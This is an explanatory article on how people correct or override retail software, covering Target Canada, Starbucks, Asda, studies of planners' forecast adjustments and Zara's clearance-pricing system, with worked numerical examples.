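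By late 2014 the stores were much better stocked. Target's new chief executive visited some of them in January 2015 and found full shelves but few customers. By then, fixing the data was evidently not enough to save the business, though customers might have stayed if the shelves had been full from the start. Target Canada had spent $7 billion and expected no profit before 2021. It closed all 133 stores, and about 17,600 people lost their jobs.

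### Starbucks and Asda in 2025

Starbucks had similar trouble more recently with newer technology, an automated ordering system that used machine learning to predict each café's sales and recommended what to order. Cunningham's *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a Reuters investigation from January 2026, reported employees' complaints that the system recommended too little. Starbucks scaled it back shortly before its autumn promotion in 2025 and gave cafés more control. Cafés then received too much seasonal food, and one barista in Connecticut threw away three garbage bags of it in a night. The software may have been holding orders down, but Starbucks changed its menu and its ordering at almost the same time, so it's hard to say which change caused the excess.

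That September, Starbucks also introduced an app from the start-up NomadGo that counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. Employees pointed a tablet at the shelves, and the app identified the products using the tablet's camera and laser sensor. According to a company statement in Global Coffee Report, cafés could now count stock eight times as often, which allowed "more precise replenishment". But ten café workers and managers told Reuters that the app frequently miscounted and mislabelled products, for instance by confusing similar types of milk. Counting more often doesn't help if the app repeats the same error each time. In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), shift supervisor Carl Addison said that when the app counted too much of a product, the café didn't receive enough of it.

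NomadGo advertised the app as 99% accurate. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rollout covered 11,300 stores. Even at that accuracy, a round in which each store counted 50 products would produce about 5,650 wrong figures.

Starbucks retired the app in May 2026, Cunningham reported. The company said it wanted all stock counted in the same way. It had earlier said the app improved product availability, but gave no figures. Starbucks also had delivery problems that no app could fix. In early 2024, fewer than a third of deliveries to its distribution centres were complete and unloaded on time, against a usual goal of at least 95%.

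The British supermarket chain Asda had a more expensive failure in 2025, when it finished replacing more than 2,500 systems connected with its former owner, Walmart. The change disrupted the flow of stock from depots to stores, and Asda (2025) reported that like-for-like sales fell by 2.8% in the third quarter. Computer Weekly's *Asda’s supply chain woes bring lessons for IT project planning* puts the project's exceptional costs for the year at £284 million, including stock lost in the disruption. A year earlier, IADS's *In the UK, Asda struggles with its SAP upgrade* (2024) described a mismatch of about £21 million between Asda's logistics system and SAP. Asda hasn't revealed precisely what went wrong in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether faulty data was to blame.

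### What an approval step can catch

A person who approves orders has a good chance of catching an error that produces a strange result. If a wrong case size turns an order for 1,000 toothbrushes into one for 100,000, a buyer who knows the product will probably stop it. Buyers can also use private information, such as news that a customer is about to close a laboratory.

Errors that produce plausible results are harder to catch, because the approver usually sees the same records the software used. Suppose Avantor's records show 60 bottles of a chemical when there are only 20. If a planner approves a transfer of all 60, warehouse staff will discover the mistake when they go to collect them. But suppose instead that customers will want 50 bottles and another 40 are on order. The software recommends cancelling the order because 60 bottles seem to be enough. The supplier agrees, the buyer sees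 nothing wrong and approves, and Avantor ends up 30 bottles short. The supplier couldn't have caught the mistake, because it doesn't know how much Avantor has or needs.

Requiring approval doesn't help when the software fails to recommend an order that is needed. Suppose a shop reorders a product when recorded stock falls below 20, and the records show 40 although the shelf is empty. No one can buy the product, so the recorded stock stays at 40 and the software never recommends an order. Switching off replenishment at Target Canada had the same effect, and requiring approval from the analysts who switched it off would hardly have helped.

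Even a buyer who reads every recommendation carefully can also easily miss small errors repeated across many products. If 3,000 orders are each 10% too large, none may look odd, but together they can overfill a warehouse. Comparing the total with the available space before approving the orders would reveal the problem.

Other errors are best caught before the software makes a recommendation. In 2014 Target Canada finally added an automatic check that blocked a purchase order if, for example, the product's barcode number was a digit short. Such a check catches impossible entries, but it would accept a width of 4 centimetres for a box that is 10 centimetres wide, so somebody still has to measure the box. Stock counts need similar checks. According to The Grocer, Asda used machine learning to compare sales with stock records and look for units that were recorded but probably not in stock. The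 software identified 1.6 million such units and alerted employees, who checked the stock by hand.

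## Demand forecasts: when planners' corrections help

Before the software works out what to order, planners can also change its demand forecast. Researchers call this a judgemental adjustment. It is easier to evaluate than most overrides because a company that keeps both forecasts can compare both with its later sales.

In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues observed how four companies forecast demand. At the start of each month or week, software projected past sales forward. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the figures. They discussed promotions, the weather, stock levels and customers' plans, including some private information, and agreed on a final forecast.

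### Scoring a correction

A common measure of accuracy is the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales:

error = 100 × |forecast − sales| / sales

Forecast value added then compares the planners' average error with the software's:

forecast value added = 1 − (average error of final forecasts / average error of software's forecasts)

A value of 20% means that the planners removed a fifth of the software's error, and a negative value means that they added to it. Researchers use several versions of this formula, but all of them compare the same two forecasts. Suppose a planner changes four forecasts:

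| Product | Software's forecast | Final forecast | Sales | Software's error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen | 150 | 190 | 200 | 25% | 5% |
| Soap | 105 | 115 | 100 | 5% | 15% |
| Soup | 120 | 90 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Umbrellas | 90 | 150 | 100 | 10% | 50% |

The planner improved two of the four forecasts, but the average error rose from 15% to 20%, so the forecast value added is 1 − 20/15, or −33%. Without the umbrellas, the average error would have fallen from 16.7% to 10%, a forecast value added of 40%. The median error fell from 15% to 12.5% even with the umbrellas, because the median doesn't depend on the size of the worst error. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same planner's changes helped.

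This measure also penalizes forecasts that are too high more heavily. A forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but a forecast of 300 for a product that sells 100 is 200% too high. A badly wrong increase can therefore raise the average error more than any cut can.

### Increases and cuts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer. In three of the four companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. Increases were much less likely to help than cuts.

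In the 2006 paper, the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. When they cut a forecast, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. When they raised one, the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, although the median error fell slightly. As with the umbrellas, some very bad increases outweighed a larger number of modest improvements.

The retailer changed far fewer forecasts, 8% in one product group and 14% in another, but its increases were worse, doubling the average error from 32.1% to 64.9%. In about half of these cases, sales were lower than the software's original forecast, so the planners did no better than chance at judging whether the forecast was too low.

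When the manufacturers had moved a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next one, the second change was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time. This suggests that the usual problem was not planners being right about a promotion but wrong about its month. If it were, an increase in the wrong direction would tend to be followed by one in the right direction.

The bias in the percentage measure doesn't explain the pattern either. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin reanalysed the drug company's data using a version of forecast value added that doesn't divide each error by sales. Cuts to the forecasts reduced the error by 20.1%, while increases raised it by 10.7%. Cuts of less than 10% made little difference, but those of 10% to 50% removed about a quarter of the error.

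The software in these companies was simple by today's standards. At the retailer, a forecast that next week's sales would equal this week's would have been more accurate than those of both the software and the planners. So some of the planners' successes may have come from correcting errors that better software would not have made.

Even so, the difference between increases and cuts also appears in other data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts, particularly large ones, usually improved them.

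### Thirty million retail forecasts

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a large European grocery chain who worked with more advanced software. An AI company produced the forecasts, and the planners could change them. The researchers collected 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day, along with data on products, weather and holidays. They used machine learning to find which circumstances led planners to change a forecast and which changes improved it.

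A product's price, its freshness and any discount were important factors in planners' changes to the forecasts. Planners often made large increases, which were frequently inaccurate. Large cuts were less common but generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, blames the planners' optimism.

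Even though the average effect was zero, the chain could have improved its forecasts by keeping the large cuts and questioning the large increases. But sales records don't show unmet demand, so they can make cuts look better than they were. If a shop orders fewer strawberries after a cut and sells out by noon, its low sales seem to confirm the cut. Planners may also have raised some forecasts deliberately so that shops would order more than they expected to sell, which can be a good decision, as the ordering example in the first section showed. This makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't necessarily make the decision worse, although changing the ordering rule would be cleaner.

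In this study, as in the earlier ones, the planners chose which forecasts to change, so nobody knows how well they would have adjusted the others.

### A trial with three levels of involvement

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which forecasts people could change. In their trial, a multinational consumer-goods manufacturer forecast orders from one of China's largest online retailers. The 50-week trial ended in April 2020 and covered all 1,888 products the retailer bought from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience in online retail.

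The software produced each forecast in six steps. Under "automation", people took no part. Under "adjustable automation", a forecaster could intervene in the two main steps. One estimated the share of the supplier's demand that came from this retailer and from each region. The other set the relative weights of the supplier's and the retailer's own forecasts. Under "augmentation", the forecaster took part in all six steps. The researchers assigned 873 products to automation and 746 to adjustable automation. They assigned only 269 to augmentation because it took forecasters more time.

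They expected the results to depend on uncertainty and on how far ahead the forecast looked. They counted a product as uncertain if it had been on sale for less than six months, and they compared forecasts for 2 weeks and 13 weeks ahead. These were the average errors:

| Forecast | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
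| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |

For established products, augmentation halved the error over 13 weeks, but limited intervention worked best over two weeks. For new products, augmentation more than doubled the error over both periods, and the differences between automation and adjustable automation could be due to chance.

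The result for new products is surprising because the software has little sales history for them, so a person's knowledge should be worth more. Revilla and colleagues argue that people are bad at telling a real trend from random variation when they have only a few months of sales data. But managers who chose which car parts to stock added more value when the parts were new, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. The findings may differ because it is easier to know that a new part will sell than to know how many units will sell in a given week.

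This study has the strongest design of the forecasting studies here because it used random assignment, but the researchers analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell early in the pandemic. About 27% of the products were new, so the augmentation group probably contained only about 70 new products, and a few terrible forecasts could have changed the average a lot.

The paper's description of the 13-week measure is also unclear. It may be the forecast divided by actual sales, so 100% would be a perfect forecast. If so, augmentation still did best for established products (22% too low, compared with 59% too high under automation) and worst for new ones.

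*Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), a co-author's master's thesis on what appears to be the same trial, also includes products that the supplier forecast with its old manual process. All three arrangements beat that process, and adjustable automation did best overall.

### Planners' reactions to AI's mistakes

Companies are replacing older forecasting models with AI, and planners may treat the new forecasts differently simply because they come from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study that tested this. The field study used about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that had switched from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system.

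In the laboratory, the researchers could tell some people that a forecast came from AI and others that it came from a traditional model, then compare their reactions to the same performance. At the retailer, the software changed along with its name, so the effects of the two are harder to separate, but the planners were doing their real jobs with real stock.

A simplified equation helps to show what the researchers were looking for:

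size of adjustment = a + b × AI + c × poor + d × AI × poor

Here "AI" is 1 if the forecast comes from AI and 0 if it comes from a traditional model, and "poor" is 1 if the forecasts have been performing badly and 0 otherwise. The number b measures whether people change AI forecasts more than traditional ones when the forecasts are good. The number c measures how much more they change a traditional model's forecasts when those forecasts are poor, and d measures any extra reaction when the poor forecasts come from AI.

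According to the journal article by McKinley, Brau and Aloysius, the AI label alone had no significant effect in the laboratory (b was indistinguishable from zero), but planners at the retailer made larger changes to AI forecasts. In both settings, people responded to poor performance, and they responded more strongly when the forecasts came from AI, so c and d were both positive. People also made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, and they generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low.

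The finding about d is the most convincing because it appeared both in the laboratory and at the retailer. The larger changes to AI forecasts in general appeared only at the retailer and could have other explanations. For example, planners may have been wary of any unfamiliar system and might have reacted the same way to a new traditional model.

McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI, so they are more disappointed when it makes a mistake. Aloysius, one of the researchers, says people know that AI uses a lot of data and complex algorithms, and also believe it can make decisions to achieve goals.

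Reacting more strongly to a forecast error can help if the error is likely to recur. Suppose the software forecasts 120 units and actual demand is 100. If the same error occurs every month, a planner who cuts the next forecast by 14 will be closer than one who cuts it by 10. But if average demand is 120 and last month's sales of 100 were a chance dip, the planner who cuts by 14 will usually do worse than the one who cuts by 10, and both would do better to leave the forecast alone. A planner can tell very little from one bad month about whether the error will recur.

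The researchers warn that strong reactions to AI's errors could make stock levels more volatile, which would raise costs and leave more shelves empty. In their summary for managers, they don't report whether this happened at the retailer or how much larger the reactions to AI were. With 575,000 observations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so the effect may matter less in practice than it sounds. Even if the effect is small, it makes sense for planners to follow the researchers' advice and step in when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems.

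### A supervisor with two forecasts

Some companies give the final choice to a supervisor. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) studies an arrangement in which an AI system makes a forecast, a planner accepts or revises it, and a supervisor chooses between the two versions. To catch the planner's bad increases, the supervisor has to know which kinds of change usually work.

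In the first of two experiments, the researchers told supervisors the overall probability that the planner's changes would improve the forecast. The supervisors' choices were too optimistic and showed mean anchoring, a pull towards the average. In the second experiment, the researchers broke the probabilities down by the direction and size of the change.

An invented example shows why the breakdown could help. If a planner's changes improve the forecast half the time, a supervisor who knows only that figure has no reason to prefer either version. But suppose large cuts improve the forecast 80% of the time, small cuts 60%, small increases 40% and large increases 20%, and all four are equally common. A supervisor who accepts every cut and rejects every increase will then choose the better forecast 70% of the time.

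The researchers also varied the gap between the probabilities. Widening the gap without adding detail made no significant difference to how much people used the guidance, but when the gap was wide, more detail led people to use the guidance more. A company whose planners are much better at some kinds of change than others should therefore show supervisors the full breakdown. These were experiments, though, and a supervisor at work can also ask the planner for a reason, which could reveal private information or make it awkward to reject a colleague's forecast.

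### Does algorithm aversion explain the bad corrections?

Fildes and Goodwin cite evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's sound advice. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people soon lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. People tend to forgive similar mistakes in a person more easily. In another study cited by Fildes and Goodwin, people made larger changes to forecasts they thought came from an algorithm than to identical forecasts they attributed to a human expert.

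This could explain why planners change so many forecasts, but not why their increases are so much worse than their cuts. A planner who only distrusted the software would have no particular reason to err upwards. Aversion also only partly fits McKinley and colleagues' results. Both of their forecasts came from algorithms, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain the stronger reaction to AI, though disappointed expectations might. And people who make smaller changes as a system improves are responding sensibly to evidence.

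Some corrections succeed because planners know things the software doesn't. In the 2006 study, manufacturers' larger increases to forecasts were in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for their smaller ones. Planners presumably make a big change when they have solid news and a small one when they have only a hunch. But Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence in the 147,000 forecasts that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

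Incentives and pressure from colleagues seem to explain more of the failures, at least at the drug company that Fildes and Goodwin studied. Managers there spent about 80 working hours a month in forecasting meetings. At one meeting, they tried to explain every recent rise and fall in sales. When someone asked why October had been low and November high, a colleague said that November was always better, then remembered that it hadn't been the year before. Marketing managers, as the experts on the market, found it hard to admit that a change might be random. Changing the forecast also let product managers show their expertise and push the figure in the direction that suited them.

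The logistics managers who prepared the first version of each forecast wanted it to look credible to these colleagues. They tried different lengths of sales history and moved the trend line with a mouse until it looked right. Their changes barely improved accuracy. The median error was 14.5%, compared with an estimated 14.8% if they had left the software alone. Fildes and Goodwin had to estimate the second figure with a different program because the company hadn't kept the software's original forecasts. Without those forecasts, the managers couldn't have found out how little their changes helped.

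Algorithm aversion only partly explains why these managers changed their software's forecasts. They had chosen the software largely because it was easy to use, and the marketing and sales staff particularly liked being able to change its forecasts. But there was some aversion, because seeing the software miss special events made people trust it less at other times.

Incentives can push forecasts up or down. Operations staff may want a high forecast so that they don't run out of stock, while sales staff who earn a bonus for beating the forecast will want a low one. Wishful thinking about sales may also cause the upward bias. The detailed evidence on meetings comes from a single company and can't show how much each cause contributes. An experiment that changed planners' bonuses, or had them work without meetings, would be more informative.

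### Keeping the useful corrections

A company can correct for planners' optimism without knowing its exact cause. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a statistical procedure for removing bias from planners' forecasts improved them. A simple version would halve every increase planners make. In the example with four products, this would lower the umbrella forecast from 150 to 120 and its error from 50% to 20%. The sunscreen forecast would get worse, but the average error across all four products would be 13.75%, lower than the software's 15% and the planner's 20%. The company would have to estimate the right reduction from its own records and check that planners didn't respond by making their increases twice as large.

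Another approach is to involve planners as little as possible. The method in *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent on planning by 38%. A planner's opinion can also be an input to the model instead of a replacement for its forecast. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) presents a method in which the algorithm learns how much weight to give human judgement. It was more accurate than several established ways of combining judgement with a model's forecasts, including letting people adjust the forecast directly.

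Planners' reasons could also help a company decide which corrections to keep, but at the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied, planners wrote many of their reasons in shorthand that nobody else could understand.

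## Clearance prices at Zara: why managers ignored good advice

Changes to a recommended price are harder to judge than changes to a forecast, because a shop charges only one price at a time and nobody sees what the other price would have earned. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, faced this problem with a system that recommended clearance prices. The system raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a trial, but after the wider rollout in 2010, managers rejected about four in ten recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and more than half in franchise countries.

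### The weekly markdown decision

Zara holds a clearance sale at the end of each of its two yearly seasons. The sale usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and each country's manager reviews prices about once a week with help from a small committee. The manager can't extend the sale, and Zara sells whatever is left afterward to wholesale buyers, sometimes by weight.

Zara's managers set each clearance price for many garments at once. *Clearance pricing optimization at Zara* (Carboni Borrasé, 2009) reports more than 11,000 new designs a year, and shop staff had to find each reduced garment and stick a new price on its tag. Zara sorts garments into groups, such as basic skirts, and divides each group into clusters of garments that had the same price during the season. Clusters that share a clearance price form a category. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien,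 2012) gives the example of four clusters of skirts that sold for €19.99, €24.99, €29.99 and €35.99 during the season. The manager might reduce the cheapest cluster to €9.99 and the other three, as one category, to €19.99.

From then on, those three clusters must have the same price. Prices can't rise, and a cluster that cost more during the season can't become cheaper than one that cost less. A manager can therefore keep a price this week and still cut it next week, but can't undo a cut.

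*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes the rule of thumb managers used before the system arrived. A weekly report gave them each category's run-out time, which is the remaining stock divided by the current rate of sales. If the stock would outlast the sale, they cut the price. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, although Zara had set no target. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set.

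### Why clearing the stock can cost money

Suppose a shop has 100 skirts and two weeks left to sell them. The price is 20, and the manager can cut it to 10. Customers buy 30 skirts a week at 20 and 50 a week at 10, and a wholesaler pays 2 for each leftover skirt.

| Price in week 1 | Price in week 2 | Skirts sold | Sales revenue | Paid by wholesaler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 80 | 1,280 |
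| 20 | 10 | 80 | 1,100 | 40 | 1,140 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

At the current price, the stock would last 3.3 weeks (100 / 30), so a manager following the old rule would cut the price. Cutting it immediately sells every skirt but brings in 280 less than keeping the current price. Zara has already paid for the skirts, so nearly all of that difference is lost profit.

The result depends on how customers respond to the lower price. A skirt sold at 20 brings in 18 more than the wholesaler would pay, and one sold at 10 brings in 8 more. Selling 30 skirts in a week at 20 therefore adds 30 × 18 = 540, while selling 50 at 10 adds 50 × 8 = 400. Cutting the price in the second week would bring in more money only if customers bought more than 67.5 skirts at the lower price (540 / 8). If they bought 70, the best plan would be to charge 20 in the first week and 10 in the second, for a total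 of 1,300.

### How the system recommends a price

Zara rarely discounts its clothes during the season, so when a sale begins it has almost no data on how customers will respond to lower prices. The system that Caro and Gallien developed with Zara first estimates normal demand for each garment from regular-season data on how many units Zara bought, how long the garment has been in the shops and how well it has been selling. It then estimates the effect of a discount from earlier clearance sales, and updates it as the current sale proceeds. From the third week, the latest week's data get 85% of the weight. The forecast also allows for the drop in sales when stock runs low and popular sizes are missing.

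In simplified form, the forecast is

demand = normal demand × (clearance price / regular price)^β

where β is a negative number that measures how strongly customers respond to price. In the example with the skirts, halving the price raises weekly demand from 30 to 50 if β is −0.74, and from 30 to 70 if β is −1.22. An error in β can therefore reverse the right decision for the second week.

The optimiser then looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue over the remaining weeks, including what the wholesaler will pay. It plans for all the clusters in a group together and follows Zara's pricing rules. Only the first week's prices take effect, because the system makes a new plan when the next sales figures arrive.

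The mathematical model doesn't account for some things a manager might notice, including competitors, customers who wait for a lower price, and customers who switch from one skirt to another when the second becomes cheaper. It also puts no direct value on shop space, which Zara increasingly needs for the new collection as the sale goes on. Zara therefore limited the number of different prices so that shops could display the remaining clothes more compactly.

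### The pilot in Belgium and Ireland

The 2008 pilot ran from January to March 2009 and covered clothes from autumn and winter 2008. In Belgium, the system recommended prices for 12 groups of more classic and expensive women's clothes, while managers priced eight groups of cheaper, younger fashion the old way. Ireland did the reverse. Managers in seven other Western European countries priced everything the old way, which showed how the two sets of groups would normally compare.

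Zara judges a clearance sale by a revenue score, which is the sale's revenue as a percentage of what the starting stock would have brought in at regular prices. If the 100 skirts in the example had a regular price of 40 each, keeping the clearance price at 20 scores 32% (1,280 / 4,000), and cutting it immediately scores 25%.

Compared with the rest of Western Europe, the groups with the system scored 2.7 points higher in Belgium and 2.6 points higher in Ireland. The Irish figure rose to 3.1 when Caro and Gallien excluded a group for which managers had often rejected the recommendations. They averaged 2.7 and 3.1 to get 2.9 points. Zara's usual score was about 50%, so this amounted to 5.8% more revenue. If they had kept the excluded group, the gain would have been about 5.3%.

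The Belgian result is more convincing than the Irish one. Caro and Gallien repeated their calculation for 2007, when nobody was using the system. The Belgian groups that later got it scored 1.7 points lower than expected that year, but the Irish ones already scored 2.3 points higher. Subtracting these differences would leave a gain of 4.4 points in Belgium and only 0.3 in Ireland. The average would still be about 2.4 points, but two countries are a small sample, and Caro and Gallien were evaluating a system they had helped to design.

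The system sold slightly more of the expensive clothes than the old process did (85% in Belgium, compared with 82% in Ireland), so it wasn't simply keeping prices high. But it sold only 80% of the cheaper clothes in Ireland, while the old process sold 90% in Belgium. The system left about twice as much of this cheaper stock unsold, which managers who followed the old rule would have seen as a failure.

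Managers and the pricing committee had the final say during the pilot too, and they followed most of the recommendations. The main exception was the Irish group that Caro and Gallien later excluded. The managers chose their own prices for that group one week, and the system's forecast of sales at those prices was 35% too high. They distrusted its recommendations for the group in the following weeks.

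### What managers did after the rollout

Zara introduced the system gradually, finishing in 2012. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers had to use the system but could override any price. In franchise countries, where another company ran the shops, managers could ignore it. Zara still expected managers to follow the system's advice most of the time, because the pilot had gone well and managers earned more when revenue was higher.

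Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 observations of prices for women's clothes from seven clearance sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. Their main analysis covers the first sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries:

| Countries | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-owned shops | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

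Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommendation was no cut, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%.

The researchers used a two-stage regression to find out when managers deviated from the recommended price. The first stage estimates the probability that a manager will reject the recommendation. The second estimates the percentage by which the manager's price will differ from it, and corrects for rejected recommendations not being a random sample. Both stages allow for differences between countries, groups of clothes and weeks, so a few stubborn managers can't account for the results.

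The researchers wanted to know whether managers deviated more when stock would take longer to sell out, and when a group contained more categories and therefore more prices to set. In countries with company-owned shops, they did both:

| Change | Probability of deviating (average 39.0%) | Size of deviation (average 11.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| One more week to sell out | +0.91 points, a 2.3% increase | +1.25 points, a 10.8% increase |
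| One more category | +2.64 points, a 6.8% increase | +2.62 points, a 22.6% increase |

The study's summary gives only the relative increases, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. With one more week, the probability that a manager deviates rises from 39.0% to about 39.9%, not to 41.3%. These effects are modest but add up, and three extra categories would raise the probability by about 8 percentage points.

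The results for the size of deviations are less certain. Both stages of the regression use the same variables, so only the assumed shape of the relationship separates them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca judged this a mild problem at most. But in countries with company-owned shops, the estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of the two stages was 1.0, the highest possible value, which suggests that the regression did not separate the stages well.

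Franchise managers also deviated more when stock was selling slowly, but each extra category made them 1.5 percentage points less likely to deviate. The evidence for the effect of extra categories is weaker, and they had no clear effect on the size of the deviations. Perhaps franchise managers were happy to let the system handle the more complicated cases. Managers of company-owned shops worked alongside each other at Zara's headquarters, and the researchers suggest they may have felt more pressure to prove themselves.

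### Two changes to the screen

The system's first screen copied the old weekly reports, so it prominently displayed stock and run-out times. In the summer sale of 2011, Zara added the revenue score for each group of clothes. A year later, it added a reference point, the manager's own score for the same group in the same week of the previous year. A score of 32 means little by itself, but a manager who sees that it was 36 a year earlier knows this year's sale is doing worse.

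To estimate the effect of each change, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchises with company-owned shops:

effect = change in franchises' adherence − change in company-owned shops' adherence

Showing the revenue score had no significant effect. Adding the reference point raised franchise adherence by 9.4 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with a starting level of 46.4% in 2010. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* also describes this as a 21% increase, which is 9.6 points divided by the starting 46.4%.

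This comparison rules out causes that would have affected both types of country equally, such as a better forecast or a poor season for fashion. It also removes the effect of any fixed difference between them. But it can't rule out something that changed only in the franchises that year, such as better training or new managers. The researchers allowed for the number of clearance sales in which each country had used the system, but franchises might still have been catching up for other reasons.

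The company-owned shops weren't a true control group either, because they got the same new screens. Their managers had helped design the changes and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, were already using the revenue score before it appeared there. If the reference point raised their adherence too, the comparison would underestimate its effect. Testing the new screens in randomly chosen countries first would have given a clearer answer.

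Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca rule out the possibility that the second change merely reminded franchise managers to use the system, because the first change would have reminded them too. That seems a little too confident, since a second reminder could work where the first had failed.

The effect also varied among managers. The quarter of franchise managers with the lowest adherence raised it by 15.3 points, while the quarter with the highest lowered it by 4.7. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move back towards the average, but that wouldn't explain the rise in the overall average.

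Zara wanted higher revenue, and its revenue scores had generally improved by winter 2013. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers earned less revenue the more often they deviated from the system's recommendations. Neither finding shows that following the system caused the improvement. Poor sales in a country could have both lowered revenue and led its manager to keep cutting prices.

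### An old habit or private information?

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers were attached to their old rule of thumb. This fits well with two patterns in their overrides, both of which the old rule would have produced. Managers cut prices most readily when stock would last too long, and when they deviated from the system's recommendations, they usually ended up with fewer categories than it recommended.

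Private information doesn't explain this pattern as easily. A manager might know about a local holiday or a rival's sale, but the system already had the stock and sales figures that determine the run-out time. The effect of the reference point is also hard to explain if managers were mostly acting on private information. Franchise managers learned nothing new about this year's customers from last year's score, yet they began to accept more recommendations.

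But managers can have good reasons to react to slow sales. The forecasts in the pilot were wrong by about 24% on average, so the system may have overestimated demand for a category that is selling slowly. Managers may also have wanted space for new clothes, a need the optimiser took into account only indirectly. The researchers say that managers' costs and incentives matched the system's objective, but a manager who looked beyond clearance revenue could still have had reason to clear the stock.

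The effect of extra categories could have a similar explanation. When a group has more prices, customers have more opportunities to switch between garments, which the system doesn't account for. Managers of company-owned shops might therefore have been right to trust it less in these cases. But franchise managers had the same system and deviated from its advice less when there were more categories, so this can't be the whole explanation.

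A preference for lower prices doesn't prove attachment to an old rule either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competing with another seller also priced below an algorithm's recommendations more often than above them. The parallel with Zara is loose, because a lower price in that game could win customers from the rival.

The old habit better explains the overall pattern, but the study can't show which individual overrides were mistakes. It treats the system's price as the best one and measures how far managers moved from it, without estimating what each override earned or lost. The pilot suggests that the system's prices were better on average, but some overrides may still have been improvements. Zara could have tested this by randomly blocking some overrides, as researchers have done at other companies, and comparing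 the results with those of the overrides it allowed. Average adherence was still below 70% after both screen changes, and without such a test Zara couldn't tell how much higher it should be.

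## Two experiments on overrides: an auto-parts chain and Zalando

Unlike Zara, an American car-parts chain and the European online fashion retailer Zalando tested their managers' overrides by blocking some at random.

### Why ordinary records don't show whether an override was right

An override is worth the profit it produces minus the profit the software's recommendation would have produced. The company sees only one of these figures. If a buyer keeps a slow-selling part that the software recommended dropping from a shop, the records show what the part earned there, but not what the shop would have earned without it.

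It is tempting to compare the cases where people overrode the software with the cases where they didn't. That comparison misleads because people tend to step in when a case is unusual. Suppose products with an override earn 50 each on average and the others earn 80, so the overrides seem to have cost 30 each. But the overridden products may have been in trouble already, and might have earned only 40 if nobody had intervened:

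50 − 80 = (50 − 40) + (40 − 80)

The effect of the overrides is 50 − 40, a gain of 10, and the remaining gap, 40 − 80, would have existed without them. The records contain the 50 and the 80 but not the 40, and more records of the same kind won't contain it either. Statistical adjustment helps if the products differ in something the company has recorded, such as age or price, but it can't correct for something only the buyer knew, which may be why the buyer intervened.

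Bail decisions raise the same problem, because nobody learns how a defendant kept in jail would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for estimating these missing outcomes and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model of high-stakes decisions to show that a person supervising a machine may never learn from experience which of them decides better.

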